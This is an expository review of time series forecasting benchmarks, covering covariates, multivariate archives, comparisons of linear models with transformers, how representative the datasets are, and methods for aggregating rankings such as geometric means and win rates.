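If it stores two univariate series, a method forecasts each shop from that shop's own past sales. A global model may apply the same formula to both, but the station's forecast does not depend on what the beach shop sold yesterday. If it stores one multivariate series with two variates, a method forecasts both shops together, and each forecast can use the past sales of both. Finally, the archive can make the station shop's sales the only *target* and add covariates. These differ in when the grocer knows their values:

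| Type | Example | Values available to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Past-only | Number of people who entered the shop | Up to the forecast origin |
| Known-future | Planned discounts, public holidays | Up to the origin and for the week ahead |
| Static | The shop's location and floor area | One value that never changes |

Measured temperature is a past-only covariate, while the weather forecast for next week is a known-future one. An archive that supplies next week's measured temperature as a known-future covariate makes the task too easy, because a forecaster would not have had that measurement in advance.

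The beach shop's sales could also be a past-only covariate for the station. The model would then receive the same numbers as in the multivariate form, but its score would depend only on its forecasts for the station.

### What an archive loses without covariates

Suppose the station shop sells 100 ice creams on an ordinary day and 200 on a discount day, and one day in five is a discount day, with no regular pattern. A method that uses only past sales can do no better than forecast 100 every day, which gives a mean absolute error of 20. A method that also uses the discount calendar makes no error. If the archive leaves out the calendar, the second method can't use it, and both get the same score.

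Shchur and colleagues report that later collections left out the covariates from the Rossmann data (daily sales from a German drugstore chain), as they did with M5. They add that most pretrained models cannot use covariates, partly because benchmarks did not test this ability.

Covariates improved forecasts much more for Rossmann than for M5. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) ran the pretrained model t0-alpha on fev-bench's tasks with and without covariates. Adding planned promotions, holidays and opening days lowered its quantile loss on daily Rossmann sales by 43%. On weekly and monthly M5 sales, adding prices, events and food-stamp days changed the loss by less than 2% in either direction. This fits the M5 competition, where using promotions and events improved exponential smoothing forecasts of total sales but not of single products in single stores. However, t0-alpha had already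 been trained on M5 data, which may have left less for the covariates to add.

Splitting a multivariate series into univariate ones keeps all the values but loses the record of which series belong together. Energy forecasters preserved these links early on, in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom), led by Tao Hong. It began in 2012 with a track on wind power and one on hierarchical electricity demand, in which the demand of local areas adds up to that of a larger region. More than 200 teams submitted over 2,000 entries. The 2014 contest added electricity prices and solar power, and the 2017 contest asked for probabilistic forecasts of hierarchical demand. One of the 2017 qualifying tracks limited teams to specified data, and another let them bring their own. Slawek Smyl, who later won M4, was among the winners of the restricted track. fev-bench includes data from all three contests,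 with covariates.

### The long-horizon collection

From 2021, most research on transformers for forecasting used nine datasets, with the test that the Informer paper had made standard. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, describe them:

| Dataset | Variates | Time steps | Frequency | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 each | 17,420 | Hourly | Load and oil temperature of electrical transformers |
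| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 each | 69,680 | 15 minutes | The same, recorded more often |
| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | Hourly | Consumption of individual clients |
| Traffic | 862 | 17,544 | Hourly | Road occupancy near San Francisco |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | Temperature, humidity and other readings in Germany |
| Exchange rates | 8 | 7,588 | Daily | Currencies of eight countries |
| Illness | 7 | 966 | Weekly | Patients with flu-like illness in the United States |

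(The electrical transformers in the first two rows have nothing to do with the neural networks of the same name.)

Each of the nine datasets has four forecast horizons, which makes 36 tasks. The horizons range from 24 to 60 weeks for the illness data and from the standard 96 to 720 steps for the others. All nine datasets are multivariate, but none has separate covariates. According to Shchur and colleagues, critics have objected that the collection contains too many similar datasets and that its tests are unrealistic.

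*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) still lists these datasets as the standard benchmarks. For most of them, researchers use the first 70% of the data for training, the next 10% for choosing settings and the last 20% for testing. They forecast from every possible origin, so neighbouring test windows overlap almost completely. For exchange rates, the test period of about 1,518 days contains some 800 windows of 720 days, but only two that do not overlap, so a method's score at this horizon depends on little more than two independent periods of exchange-rate data.

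### Linear models against transformers

Zeng and colleagues compared five transformers with very simple models. Their basic linear model calculates each future value as a weighted sum of the last 336 values. For a horizon of 96 steps, it has 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights. It uses the same weights for every variate and never uses one variate to forecast another. A version called DLinear first splits the history into a moving average and a remainder, then applies a separate set of weights to each.

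The table shows mean squared errors on rescaled data for DLinear, for FEDformer (the most accurate of the five transformers on these tasks) and for a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Dataset | DLinear, 96 steps | FEDformer, 96 | Last value, 96 | DLinear, 720 steps | FEDformer, 720 | Last value, 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | **0.140** | 0.193 | 1.588 | **0.203** | 0.246 | 1.647 |
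| Traffic | **0.410** | 0.587 | 2.723 | **0.466** | 0.626 | 2.811 |
| Weather | **0.176** | 0.217 | 0.259 | **0.323** | 0.403 | 0.465 |
| Exchange rates | **0.081** | 0.148 | **0.081** | **0.643** | 1.195 | 0.823 |
| ETTh1 | **0.375** | 0.376 | 1.295 | **0.472** | 0.506 | 1.339 |

The best of the three linear models had an error at least 20% lower than the best transformer's on 21 of the 36 tasks. On exchange rates, even repeating the last value beat every transformer, as expected if the rates are close to a random walk.

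The comparison was not quite even, because the linear models used 336 past values and the transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues defend this by saying that longer inputs did not help the transformers and sometimes made them worse. They also report results for a plain linear model with 96 inputs. On exchange rates it still won easily, with an error of 0.084 at the shortest horizon against FEDformer's 0.148. But on ETTh1 it lost to FEDformer at all four horizons, with an error of 0.400 against 0.376 at the shortest. The linear models' success on some datasets thus depended on their longer inputs.

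Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the transformers had learned little from some of the data. When the researchers shuffled the input values, the linear model's error on exchange rates rose by 27%, while FEDformer's did not change, so FEDformer had evidently not used the order of the values. On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%.

Regular cycles probably explain much of the linear models' success. A linear model can reproduce a daily cycle by giving a large weight to the value 24 hours earlier. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) supports this explanation with theory and experiments, and adds that linear models generally struggle with signals that have no cycle and with multivariate series whose variates have different cycles.

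These results also show how little the collection tested multivariate forecasting. A model that forecast each of 862 road sensors separately beat transformers that could combine the sensors' readings. Later transformers did better than the five that Zeng and colleagues tested, but one of them, PatchTST, also forecasts each variate from its own past.

### No lasting winner

New models continued to set records on these datasets. PatchTST's developers reported that it had the lowest squared error in 87.5% of their comparisons, and the developers of two later models, TimeMixer and TimeXer, reported 93.8% and 85.7%. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which each new architecture is reported as the best until another replaces it, although simple models often do as well.

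Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks to find good settings for each. They conclude that slight changes to a test can overturn the belief that newer models are better. An earlier version of the study, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), covers five models and describes several such changes:

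- iTransformer had the lowest average squared error over all 14 datasets, 0.57 against 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Without a single dataset, MotorImagery, the four scored between 0.48 and 0.51.
- On six common datasets, the winner depended on which of the four horizons the researchers left out. TimeXer won without 96 or 192 steps, DLinear without 336, and iTransformer without 720.
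- Tuning DLinear's settings lowered its error on one weather task by about 15%, so a new model can appear better simply because its developers tuned it and not its competitors.
- iTransformer's developers had averaged the four similar ETT datasets into one result, which raised their model's share of wins from 33% to 71%.

Brigato and colleagues then built their own model, iPatch, which had the best average rank of the six. A Friedman test, which checks whether methods' ranks differ by more than chance, gave a p-value of 0.95, meaning that differences at least this large would occur 95% of the time if all six models were equally good. This undermines claims that any of them is the best, but it does not prove that they are equally good, because there were only fourteen datasets, four of them the ETT datasets, and a test based on ranks ignores the size of each win.

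The study also compared PatchTST with iTransformer, which, unlike PatchTST, combines variates. Brigato and colleagues did not find that iTransformer did relatively better on datasets whose variates resemble each other, where combining them might be expected to help. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, warns that most such comparisons fix the input at 96 past values, which can favor one type of model. Brigato and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the input length separately for each model.

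### Measuring the value of extra variables

The fairest way to measure the value of extra variables is to run the same model with and without them. Shchur and colleagues did this on fev-bench. Of its 100 tasks, 30 have known-future covariates, 24 have past-only covariates and 19 have static covariates; some tasks have more than one type. Their covariate experiment used the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, and a separate experiment used the 35 multivariate tasks. The table gives skill scores on quantile loss.

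| Model | Extra information | Without it | With it | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Covariates | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | Covariates | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| Chronos-2 | Other variates | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1.3% |
| Toto | Other variates | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |

The last column is calculated from the skill scores. Chronos-2's error falls from 59.1% to 53.0% of the seasonal naive forecast's error, a reduction of about a tenth.

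An average over all 100 tasks understates this benefit. TiRex, which ignores covariates, is 4.7 points behind Chronos-2 on the full benchmark but 8.3 points behind on the 42 tasks with covariates. Without its covariates, Chronos-2 would lead TiRex by only 2.2 points on those tasks.

Meyer and colleagues found similar average gains for t0-alpha. Known-future covariates raised its skill score from 36.7% to 43.0% over 30 tasks, but made its forecasts worse on 11 of them. The largest increase in error was 15%, on an electricity series at 15-minute intervals with weather covariates. The largest benefit they describe was for German electricity prices, where the grid operator's forecasts of demand, wind and solar power cut the loss by 51%.

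That task and daily Rossmann sales account for about 40% of t0-alpha's total improvement, measured on the logarithmic scale that the skill score uses. On the other 28 tasks, the average reduction in error was about 6.5%, compared with 10% across all 30. Covariates can therefore help a lot, but a forecaster should test each one on past data.

On the German price data, Meyer and colleagues also shifted the covariates in time. A shift of 16 hours roughly doubled the loss, to about the level without covariates. The model had evidently learned to match each hour's price with the expected demand and generation for that hour.

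### Why joint forecasting gains so little

The small gain from joint forecasting has at least three possible explanations: one variable's past may rarely help predict another, the benchmark datasets may lack useful links between variables, or the models may fail to use the links that exist.

Two series can be strongly correlated without helping to predict each other. Hot weather raises ice cream sales at the station and the beach on the same day, but yesterday's beach sales may not improve a forecast of tomorrow's station sales that already uses yesterday's station sales. They would help if beach sales *led* station sales, for example if holidaymakers bought ice cream at the beach and again at the station on their way home a day later. Known-future covariates have an advantage over past-only ones because they contain information about the forecast period itself. In Meyer and colleagues' test,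 past-only covariates helped less, raising t0-alpha's skill score from 32.9% to 35.6% over 12 tasks.

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretrained models can use a leading series when it contains all the information they need for the forecast. Their SimpleTimeBench consists of artificial series from 28 processes, such as straight lines, sine waves and random walks. In one set of tests, the covariate is a copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead, which is also the length of the forecast horizon. The next 48 values of the target are therefore already in the covariate's history, and a model only has to copy them.

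Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto mostly failed to do so. On random walks, adding the covariate reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the naive forecast, although a perfect forecast was possible. When the researchers instead supplied the target's future values as a known-future covariate, Chronos-2 reproduced them almost perfectly. It could match two series at the same time step but could not apply a delay.

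Further training on suitable examples lowered Chronos-2's errors by 17% to 24%, so its design does not rule out learning from leading series. But training it on all of SimpleTimeBench at once helped only marginally. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the model's architecture is a limit, though they acknowledge that longer or different training might help.

They also tested two real series. The first was the hourly flow of the Delaware River at two points about 100 miles apart, where changes at the upstream point reach the downstream one about 14 hours later. The second was NVIDIA's share price, with future prices deliberately included in a leading covariate. The table shows MASE.

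| Data | Model | Without the leading series | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| NVIDIA | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

DLinear, with only 840 parameters here, gained far more from the leading series in both cases. But it had trained on the data and could learn the delay, while Chronos-2 had to infer it from the history. On the river data, Chronos-2 still came within 1% of DLinear's final score. The NVIDIA result is stronger evidence against Chronos-2, but a real forecaster would not have the next day's share price.

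These tests show that current models miss at least one simple kind of link between variables, so the small gains on fev-bench are weak evidence that such links do not matter. The tests do not show how many of fev-bench's 35 multivariate tasks contain a useful link. On GIFT-Eval's multivariate data, Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that including the other variates lowered Chronos-2's MASE from 0.81 to 0.77, a larger gain than on fev-bench. Moirai's MASE stayed at 0.93, and Toto's fell only from 0.73 to 0.72. They point out that either the data or the models could be responsible.

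One way to find out would be to train a small model such as DLinear on each of the 35 tasks, with and without the other variates. If it gained much more from them than Chronos-2 did, the pretrained models would be failing to use helpful links between variates. If it also gained nothing, the datasets would probably contain few simple links. Ghoroghchian and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include multivariate series in which one variable is known to lead another.

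## How well the archives represent real forecasting problems

Nobody has a complete list of the world's time series, and many are held in private company databases. Researchers therefore cannot directly check whether M4 or the Monash archive contains the right share of seasonal series or of series with many zeros. Instead, they measure features of each series and compare collections by these features.

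### Maps of time series

The usual analysis starts with five numbers for each series:

| Feature | What it measures | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Trend strength | How much a smooth trend explains once seasonality is gone | Long-term movement dominates |
| Seasonal strength | How much a repeating pattern explains once the trend is gone | Regular cycles dominate |
| Spectral entropy | How evenly fast and slow waves share the variation | The series resembles noise |
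| First-order autocorrelation | Correlation between neighbouring values | Each value is close to the last |
| Box–Cox parameter λ | Which transformation makes the fluctuations roughly constant in size | Near 1, none is needed; near 0, a logarithm is |

The two strengths use the formula that TIME later adopted. For entropy, let $f(\omega)$ be the share of a series' variation that comes from waves repeating at rate $\omega$. Then

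$$H=-\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\omega)\log f(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Spectral entropy is low when a few waves dominate a series, and such a series is usually easier to forecast. But low entropy does not mean that a sophisticated method will help. A random walk has low entropy because slow movements account for most of its variation, yet no method beats the naive forecast on it.

Principal component analysis reduces the five features of each series to two coordinates. It first puts the features on a common scale. The horizontal coordinate is the weighted sum of the features that varies most from series to series, and the vertical coordinate is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Each series becomes a point, and each collection becomes a cloud of points.

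Kang, Hyndman and Smith-Miles (2017), in *Visualising forecasting algorithm performance using time series instance spaces*, drew such a map of M3, with the length of the season as a sixth feature. They found M3 less diverse than they would have liked, and developed a way to generate artificial series with chosen features to fill the sparse areas. A talk on the same work, *Exploring time series collections used for forecast evaluation* (Hyndman, Kang and Smith-Miles, 2016), compares MASE on the M3 series and on generated ones:

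| Method | M3, yearly | Generated, yearly | M3, all | Generated, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.17 | **1.93** | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| Seasonal naive | 3.17 | **1.93** | 1.76 | **1.51** |
| Theta | **2.77** | 2.09 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.86 | 2.67 | **1.43** | 1.56 |
| ARIMA | 2.96 | 2.46 | 1.46 | **1.51** |

Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA were all more accurate than the naive forecast on the yearly M3 data, but less accurate than it on the generated yearly series. Theta's poor overall score on the generated data may be due to a software problem, since its quarterly and monthly errors were close to those of the naive forecast, as if seasonality had been left out.

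The experiment shows that M3's rankings depend on its mix of series. It does not show which ranking a forecaster should expect in practice, because nobody knows how common series like the generated ones are. Even a diverse collection is representative only if it contains each kind of series in its real proportion, and average error depends on those proportions.

### The dispute over M4

In *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020) compared older benchmark datasets with M4, which they used as a stand-in for the real world, and concluded that many popular older benchmarks may deviate from reality. The comparison is good evidence that the older collections differ from M4, but it cannot show that M4 itself is realistic. M4's series were a random sample from the ForeDeCk database, so they should resemble that database, including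 its tilt towards business and economics. Three of the four researchers also wrote the official report on M4.

Practitioners were less satisfied with M4. In a 2020 commentary, Fry and Brundage asked for more high-frequency data, product hierarchies and outside variables such as prices. They suspected that pure machine learning methods did badly in M4 because such information was missing. ForecastPro's developers, who had won on M4's weekly data, said many of those series differed from the ones they usually saw in business.

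*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) compares the M3 and M4 series with data from six contests that companies had held on Kaggle. It maps the series by five features, using two coordinates that capture 78% of the variation in those features. Most M3 and M4 series lie where trend and autocorrelation are strong, while the Kaggle series lie further towards high entropy. Some of the grocery sales series from Corporación Favorita fall outside the area that M4 covers. Frequency probably explains much of the difference, since most M-competition series are monthly, quarterly or yearly and all the Kaggle series are daily or weekly.

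M4 excluded intermittent series, in which some values are zero, whereas Bojer and Meldgaard found some intermittency in more than 98% of the series in four of the six contests. That figure can mislead because they replaced missing values with zeros, and some values were missing because a shop was closed. A drugstore that closes every Sunday has a zero every week, but its sales are far easier to forecast than those of a spare part that sells at random.

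Godahewa and colleagues used the same five features to map the Monash archive. Their datasets ranged from 72 series to more than 100,000, so they calculated the map's axes from a random sample of at most 300 series per dataset to prevent the largest datasets from determining them. They then placed every series on the map. M-competition data again fell in a different area of the map from high-entropy data such as web traffic and car parts. Nine of the 20 datasets they plotted came from M3 and M4, and only one was an energy dataset. Four of the archive's seven energy datasets were too large for the feature software.

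For daily sales of single products, the practitioners have the stronger argument. M4 is a more reasonable sample of monthly and yearly economic data. The Kaggle contests are not representative of business either, because four of the six came from retailers, and only companies willing to publish their data could hold one. Bojer and Meldgaard acknowledge that the contests cover a narrower range of business problems than M4.

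Similar features can also hide differences that matter. Theodorou and colleagues, in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, based their finding that M5 resembles two other grocers on 42 features, selected from a pool of 2,508. Yet their own classification by zeros and by the variability of sales gives quite different mixes:

| Type of series | M5 (Walmart) | Greek supermarket chain | Corporación Favorita |
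|---|---|---|---|
| Many zeros, steady sales otherwise | 73% | 30% | 25% |
| Many zeros, variable sales otherwise | 17% | 42% | 31% |
| Few zeros, variable sales | 3% | 18% | 21% |
| Few zeros, steady sales | 7% | 11% | 23% |

About 90% of Walmart's M5 series have many zeros, compared with 56% at Favorita. Walmart keeps its prices low all year, while the other two retailers rely on promotions, which may partly explain why their sales vary more. The study did not use prices or promotions as inputs, so it does not show how useful they would be at each company.

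### What won the six Kaggle contests

| Contest | Series | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales (2014) | 3,331, weekly | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and simple averages, after removing noise with patterns shared across stores |
| Walmart sales in stormy weather (2015) | 255, daily | A smooth baseline for each series, plus one linear regression for all |
| Rossmann drugstores (2015) | 1,115, daily | Gradient-boosted trees |
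| Wikipedia page visits (2017) | About 145,000, daily | Recurrent neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita groceries (2018) | About 210,000, daily | Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks |
| Recruit restaurant visitors (2018) | 821, daily | Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks |

In each contest, the better of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts had an error at least 36% higher than the winner's. For Rossmann and Favorita, its error was more than twice the winner's. But the naive forecasts ignored promotions and holidays, so they are a weak standard. In the Rossmann contest, the winner's lead shrank to 31% against a simple table of median sales by store, weekday, year and promotion.

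Simple methods sometimes did almost as well as the winners. The third-place entry in the 2014 Walmart contest lined up the holidays and averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, with adjustments for growth and warm days. It was 4% worse than the winner. In the restaurant contest, a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates its estimate of a series with each new value, finished 33rd but was 2.4% worse than the winner.

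Outside information helped when it described events that directly change sales. Promotions and holidays were essential for Rossmann, and reservations were useful for the restaurants. Weather data added little even in the contest about stormy weather, although contestants had the actual weather instead of a forecast. They also had sales from after each storm, so part of the task was filling gaps in the data.

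The shift from statistical methods to trees and neural networks has at least two possible causes. The later datasets were different, but the tools had also improved, and contestants copied what had worked before. LightGBM, for example, first appeared in these contests in the Favorita competition. The comparison cannot separate the two causes, and many contestants never described their methods. Still, Bojer and Meldgaard completed the review before the M5 results were known, and its main lesson held in the M5, where all five prize-winners used gradient-boosted trees or neural networks.

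### Which fields the archives cover

Archives often describe their coverage by field. The table counts four fields in the collections that label their data this way.

| Collection | Unit | Energy | Finance | Transport | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | Series | No group | 308 | No group | No group |
| M4 | Series | No group | 24,534 | No group | No group |
| Monash, first version | Datasets | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
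| GIFT-Eval | Datasets | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An archive's domain labels can mislead readers about what it covers. Godahewa and colleagues file COVID-19 deaths and American births in the Monash archive under "Nature", together with sunspots and river flow. GIFT-Eval files both under healthcare, so it only appears to cover more health data than Monash. Each archive has one other health dataset, the same set of monthly hospital counts. All three datasets are aggregate counts, so a good healthcare score is not evidence that a model can forecast a patient's heart rate.

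Monash has two finance datasets, both labelled "Banking". One contains cash withdrawals, and the other is the mostly artificial CIF 2016 data. GIFT-Eval's only dataset in economics and finance is M4, which mixes share prices with company and national statistics. GIFT-Eval has many energy tasks, but they all come from four datasets: one on electricity use, one on solar power and two on electrical transformers. None covers wind power or electricity prices.

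Some kinds of data are missing from the archives because they do not fit the format. A hospital may measure blood pressure every few minutes during an operation and twice a day afterwards. ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues, in *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data*, object that benchmarks convert such records to evenly spaced times. They found that this can greatly reduce accuracy, and that the loss depends on the model's architecture. They propose a benchmark for nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate that keeps the original measurement times.

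### Whether the field predicts the best method

The Kaggle contests suggest that the field the data comes from is a poor guide to which type of method will work best. Four of the contests concerned retail sales, and the winning methods ranged from exponential smoothing to neural networks. The Monash map also shows that series from different fields can look alike and that series with the same frequency can differ, so neither field nor frequency is enough to describe a series. Hourly electricity use and hourly road traffic have similar clouds of points on the map, while daily cash withdrawals, daily M4 series and daily web visits differ from one another.

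The field may also matter for pretrained models because they had more training data from some fields than from others. Aksu and colleagues suspected that limited training data contributed to the models' weak results on transport and on web and cloud data, but they also pointed to the series themselves. The transport series had the highest entropy and weakest trends in GIFT-Eval, and the web and cloud series were among those whose variability changed most over time.

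*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tests pretrained models on data recorded after their release. It finds that the fields in their training data help explain where the models do well, while neither regular cycles nor entropy does. The largest advantage was in the field that supplied most of one model's training data, at the same recording frequencies, and only that model's family had it. This suggests that training data matters, but one such case cannot rule out other differences between the fields.

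*Does Cross-Domain Pre-Training Truly Help Time-Series Foundation Models?* reports that pretraining on data from other fields improves accuracy in some fields and severely harms it in others, often in counterintuitive ways. A field's name is therefore useful mainly for checking what a pretrained model has learned from, and less useful for choosing between methods such as decision trees and exponential smoothing.

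### Tests for each field

Syed, Ahamed and Wasi (2026) argue in *Position: Time-Series Foundation Models Require Explicit Domain-Level Benchmarks* that overall averages hide failures in fields with few datasets. They tested seven pretrained models on 72 datasets from healthcare, finance, energy, nature, transport and retail, and no model was best in all six fields. They want benchmarks to report results for each field separately and to test how well models transfer from one field to another.

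Another position paper, *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), goes further, arguing that advances in general forecasting networks barely help researchers in fields such as traffic or weather. One of its arguments is that the error on new data has a lower limit proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of time the data cover. Halving this limit would take four times as much history for any architecture, including a specialized one, so this argument alone does not favor specialized models.

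BOOM is a specialised benchmark of measurements from monitored computer systems, made by Datadog, which sells monitoring software. An engineer who has to forecast server load can learn more from BOOM than from an average score across datasets that include tourism and river flow. But Datadog also develops the forecasting model Toto, and other companies' systems may behave differently.

### Tests for each capability

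*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, from October 2026, proposes testing capabilities instead of fields. The method takes a real series, strengthens one of eight structural features, such as the slope of its trend, and checks whether the model's forecast changes by the right amount. If $\Delta y_r$ is the change in the actual value at step $r$ and $\Delta\hat y_r$ the change in the forecast, the score is

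$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_r(\Delta\hat y_r-\Delta y_r)^2}{\sum_r(\Delta y_r)^2}}$$

If a steeper trend raises the next three values by 10, 20 and 30, but the forecasts rise by only 5, 10 and 15, the score is 0.5. Forecasts that match the change exactly score 0, and forecasts that do not change score 1.

The pretrained model TimesFM 3.0 was the most accurate on most features but responded relatively weakly to steeper trends. Straight-line extrapolation responded best to them, as expected, because the test makes the trend more linear. Training Chronos-2 only to respond correctly cut its response error by 21% but raised its MASE by 12%, so responding correctly to an artificial change does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

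Recommending models by their response scores succeeded in 145 of 211 cases, compared with 138 for the overall ranking, a difference that could be due to chance. The test does give developers something specific to fix. However, it starts from the series in GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, so it can exaggerate patterns in those series but cannot add kinds of data that are missing, such as irregular clinical records.

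### One broad archive or many specialised ones

A broad archive can test general claims, and it makes selective reporting easier to spot because everyone can see which datasets a researcher left out. With dozens of specialised benchmarks, developers could again choose the few on which their model does well. But specialised benchmarks can have realistic horizons, covariates and measurement times, which are hard to get right for every field at once.

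Specialised tests are also less precise because they use fewer datasets. If the gap between two methods varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the average gap is 1.8 points with 72 independent datasets. Splitting those datasets evenly among six fields leaves 12 per field and raises the standard error to 4.3 points. GIFT-Eval has three health datasets, which would give a standard error of 8.7 points. Scores for individual fields would often be too imprecise to distinguish between good models unless the archives first added many more datasets.

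The two approaches can share the same data. A broad archive could require a minimum number of independent sources for each field, publish results by field and by structural feature, and let specialists contribute tasks with their own horizons and inputs. Defenders of existing benchmarks, whose view Syed and colleagues also present, say the benchmarks already provide enough detail. GIFT-Eval does publish results by field, but more detailed reporting cannot make up for having only one dataset of hospital counts.

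## Turning results on many datasets into one ranking

Running several methods on many tasks produces a table of errors, with a row for each task and a column for each method. To rank the methods, a benchmark has to reduce each column to one number. Averaging the raw errors gives hard tasks too much influence, so most archives first divide each error by the error of a baseline, usually the seasonal naive forecast, on the same task. The table below shows invented ratios for three methods. Lower is better, and a ratio of 1 matches the baseline.

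| Task | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | **0.80** | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean | **0.71** | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Comparisons won | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | **5 of 8** |

Each method ranks first under one of the three summaries. B never does badly, A does extremely well on one task, and C is slightly better than B on most tasks but fails badly on the last.

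### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose a method halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another, so the ratios of its error to the baseline's are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the method look 25% worse than the baseline. But dividing the baseline's errors by the method's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which makes the baseline look 25% worse. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1 whichever way the errors are divided.

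Qiao and colleagues use the geometric mean in TIME partly for this symmetry and partly because very large ratios affect it less. Shchur and colleagues add that the geometric mean ranks methods in the same order whichever baseline their scores are divided by.

The geometric mean does not suit every user. The method with ratios of 0.5 and 2 has a geometric mean of 1, but it would cost a company 25% more than the baseline if the baseline's errors on the two tasks cost the same amount and costs rise in proportion to errors. The geometric mean is also sensitive to very small ratios. Method A leads the table only because its ratio on the first task is 0.2. If that ratio were 0.4, its geometric mean would be 0.85 and B would lead.

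fev-bench's skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean. Write $E_{rj}$ for the error of method $j$ on task $r$, $E_{r\beta}$ for the baseline's error and $R$ for the number of tasks:

$$S_j=1-\exp\left(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right)$$

The clip function raises ratios below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers ratios above 100 to 100. Without the lower limit, a perfect forecast on a single task would make the geometric mean zero and give the method a skill score of 100%. With the limit, a near-perfect result on one of 100 tasks can lower the geometric mean by at most 4.5% compared with matching the baseline on that task.

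### Win rates, ranks and Bradley–Terry scores

The win rate is the share of comparisons that a method wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For $M$ methods,

$$W_j=\frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\ne j}\left(\mathbf 1\{E_{rj}<E_{rk}\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{E_{rj}=E_{rk}\}\right)$$

Many benchmarks report average rank instead, but it contains the same information. A method that ranks third of 21 on a task beats 18 of its 20 opponents there. Averaging over all tasks gives

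$$W_j=1-\frac{\text{average rank}_j-1}{M-1}$$

Chronos-2's win rate of 91.4% among the 21 methods in the fev-bench paper therefore means an average rank of 2.7.

Bradley–Terry scores, which are closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players, give each method a strength $\theta$. The model assumes that method $j$ beats method $k$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\theta_k)}}$$

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths make each method's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. If every method runs every task, a stronger method has more expected wins than a weaker one because it has better odds against every opponent they share. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by win rate, as Shchur and colleagues prove. Average rank also gives this order, so leading on all three measures is no more evidence than leading on one. The measures can differ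 when some methods skip tasks, because Bradley–Terry scores account for the strength of the opponents each method faced.

### What win rates hide

Win rates don't measure the size of each win. On fev-bench's quantile loss, exponential smoothing has a win rate of 33.0%, well above the seasonal naive forecast's 19.6%, but its failures are so large that its average error ratio is 1.27, a skill score of −26.8%. The statistical ensemble has a higher win rate than CatBoost's gradient-boosted trees (45.5% against 34.4%) but a lower skill score (20.7% against 23.0%).

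A win rate also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues listed Chronos-2 with a win rate of 81.2% on the same 100 tasks, about ten points lower than in the fev-bench paper. Its skill score was 47.3% in both, but its win rate fell because the newer comparison included stronger models such as TimesFM-3.0 and Toto-2.0.

New entrants can reverse the order of two existing methods. Suppose two more methods join the invented table, both with ratios of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. B beats both on the last task, while C never beats either. B now wins 6 of 16 comparisons and C wins 5 of 16, so B overtakes C even though their forecasts and skill scores haven't changed.

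### Tests based on ranks

A method may lead in any of these summaries by luck. Makridakis and Hibon drew their conclusions from the M3 competition without formal tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, later compared each method with the best one and with the average. They found significant differences in accuracy and confirmed that complexity and accuracy were unrelated, but they considered it unproven that combined forecasts were superior.

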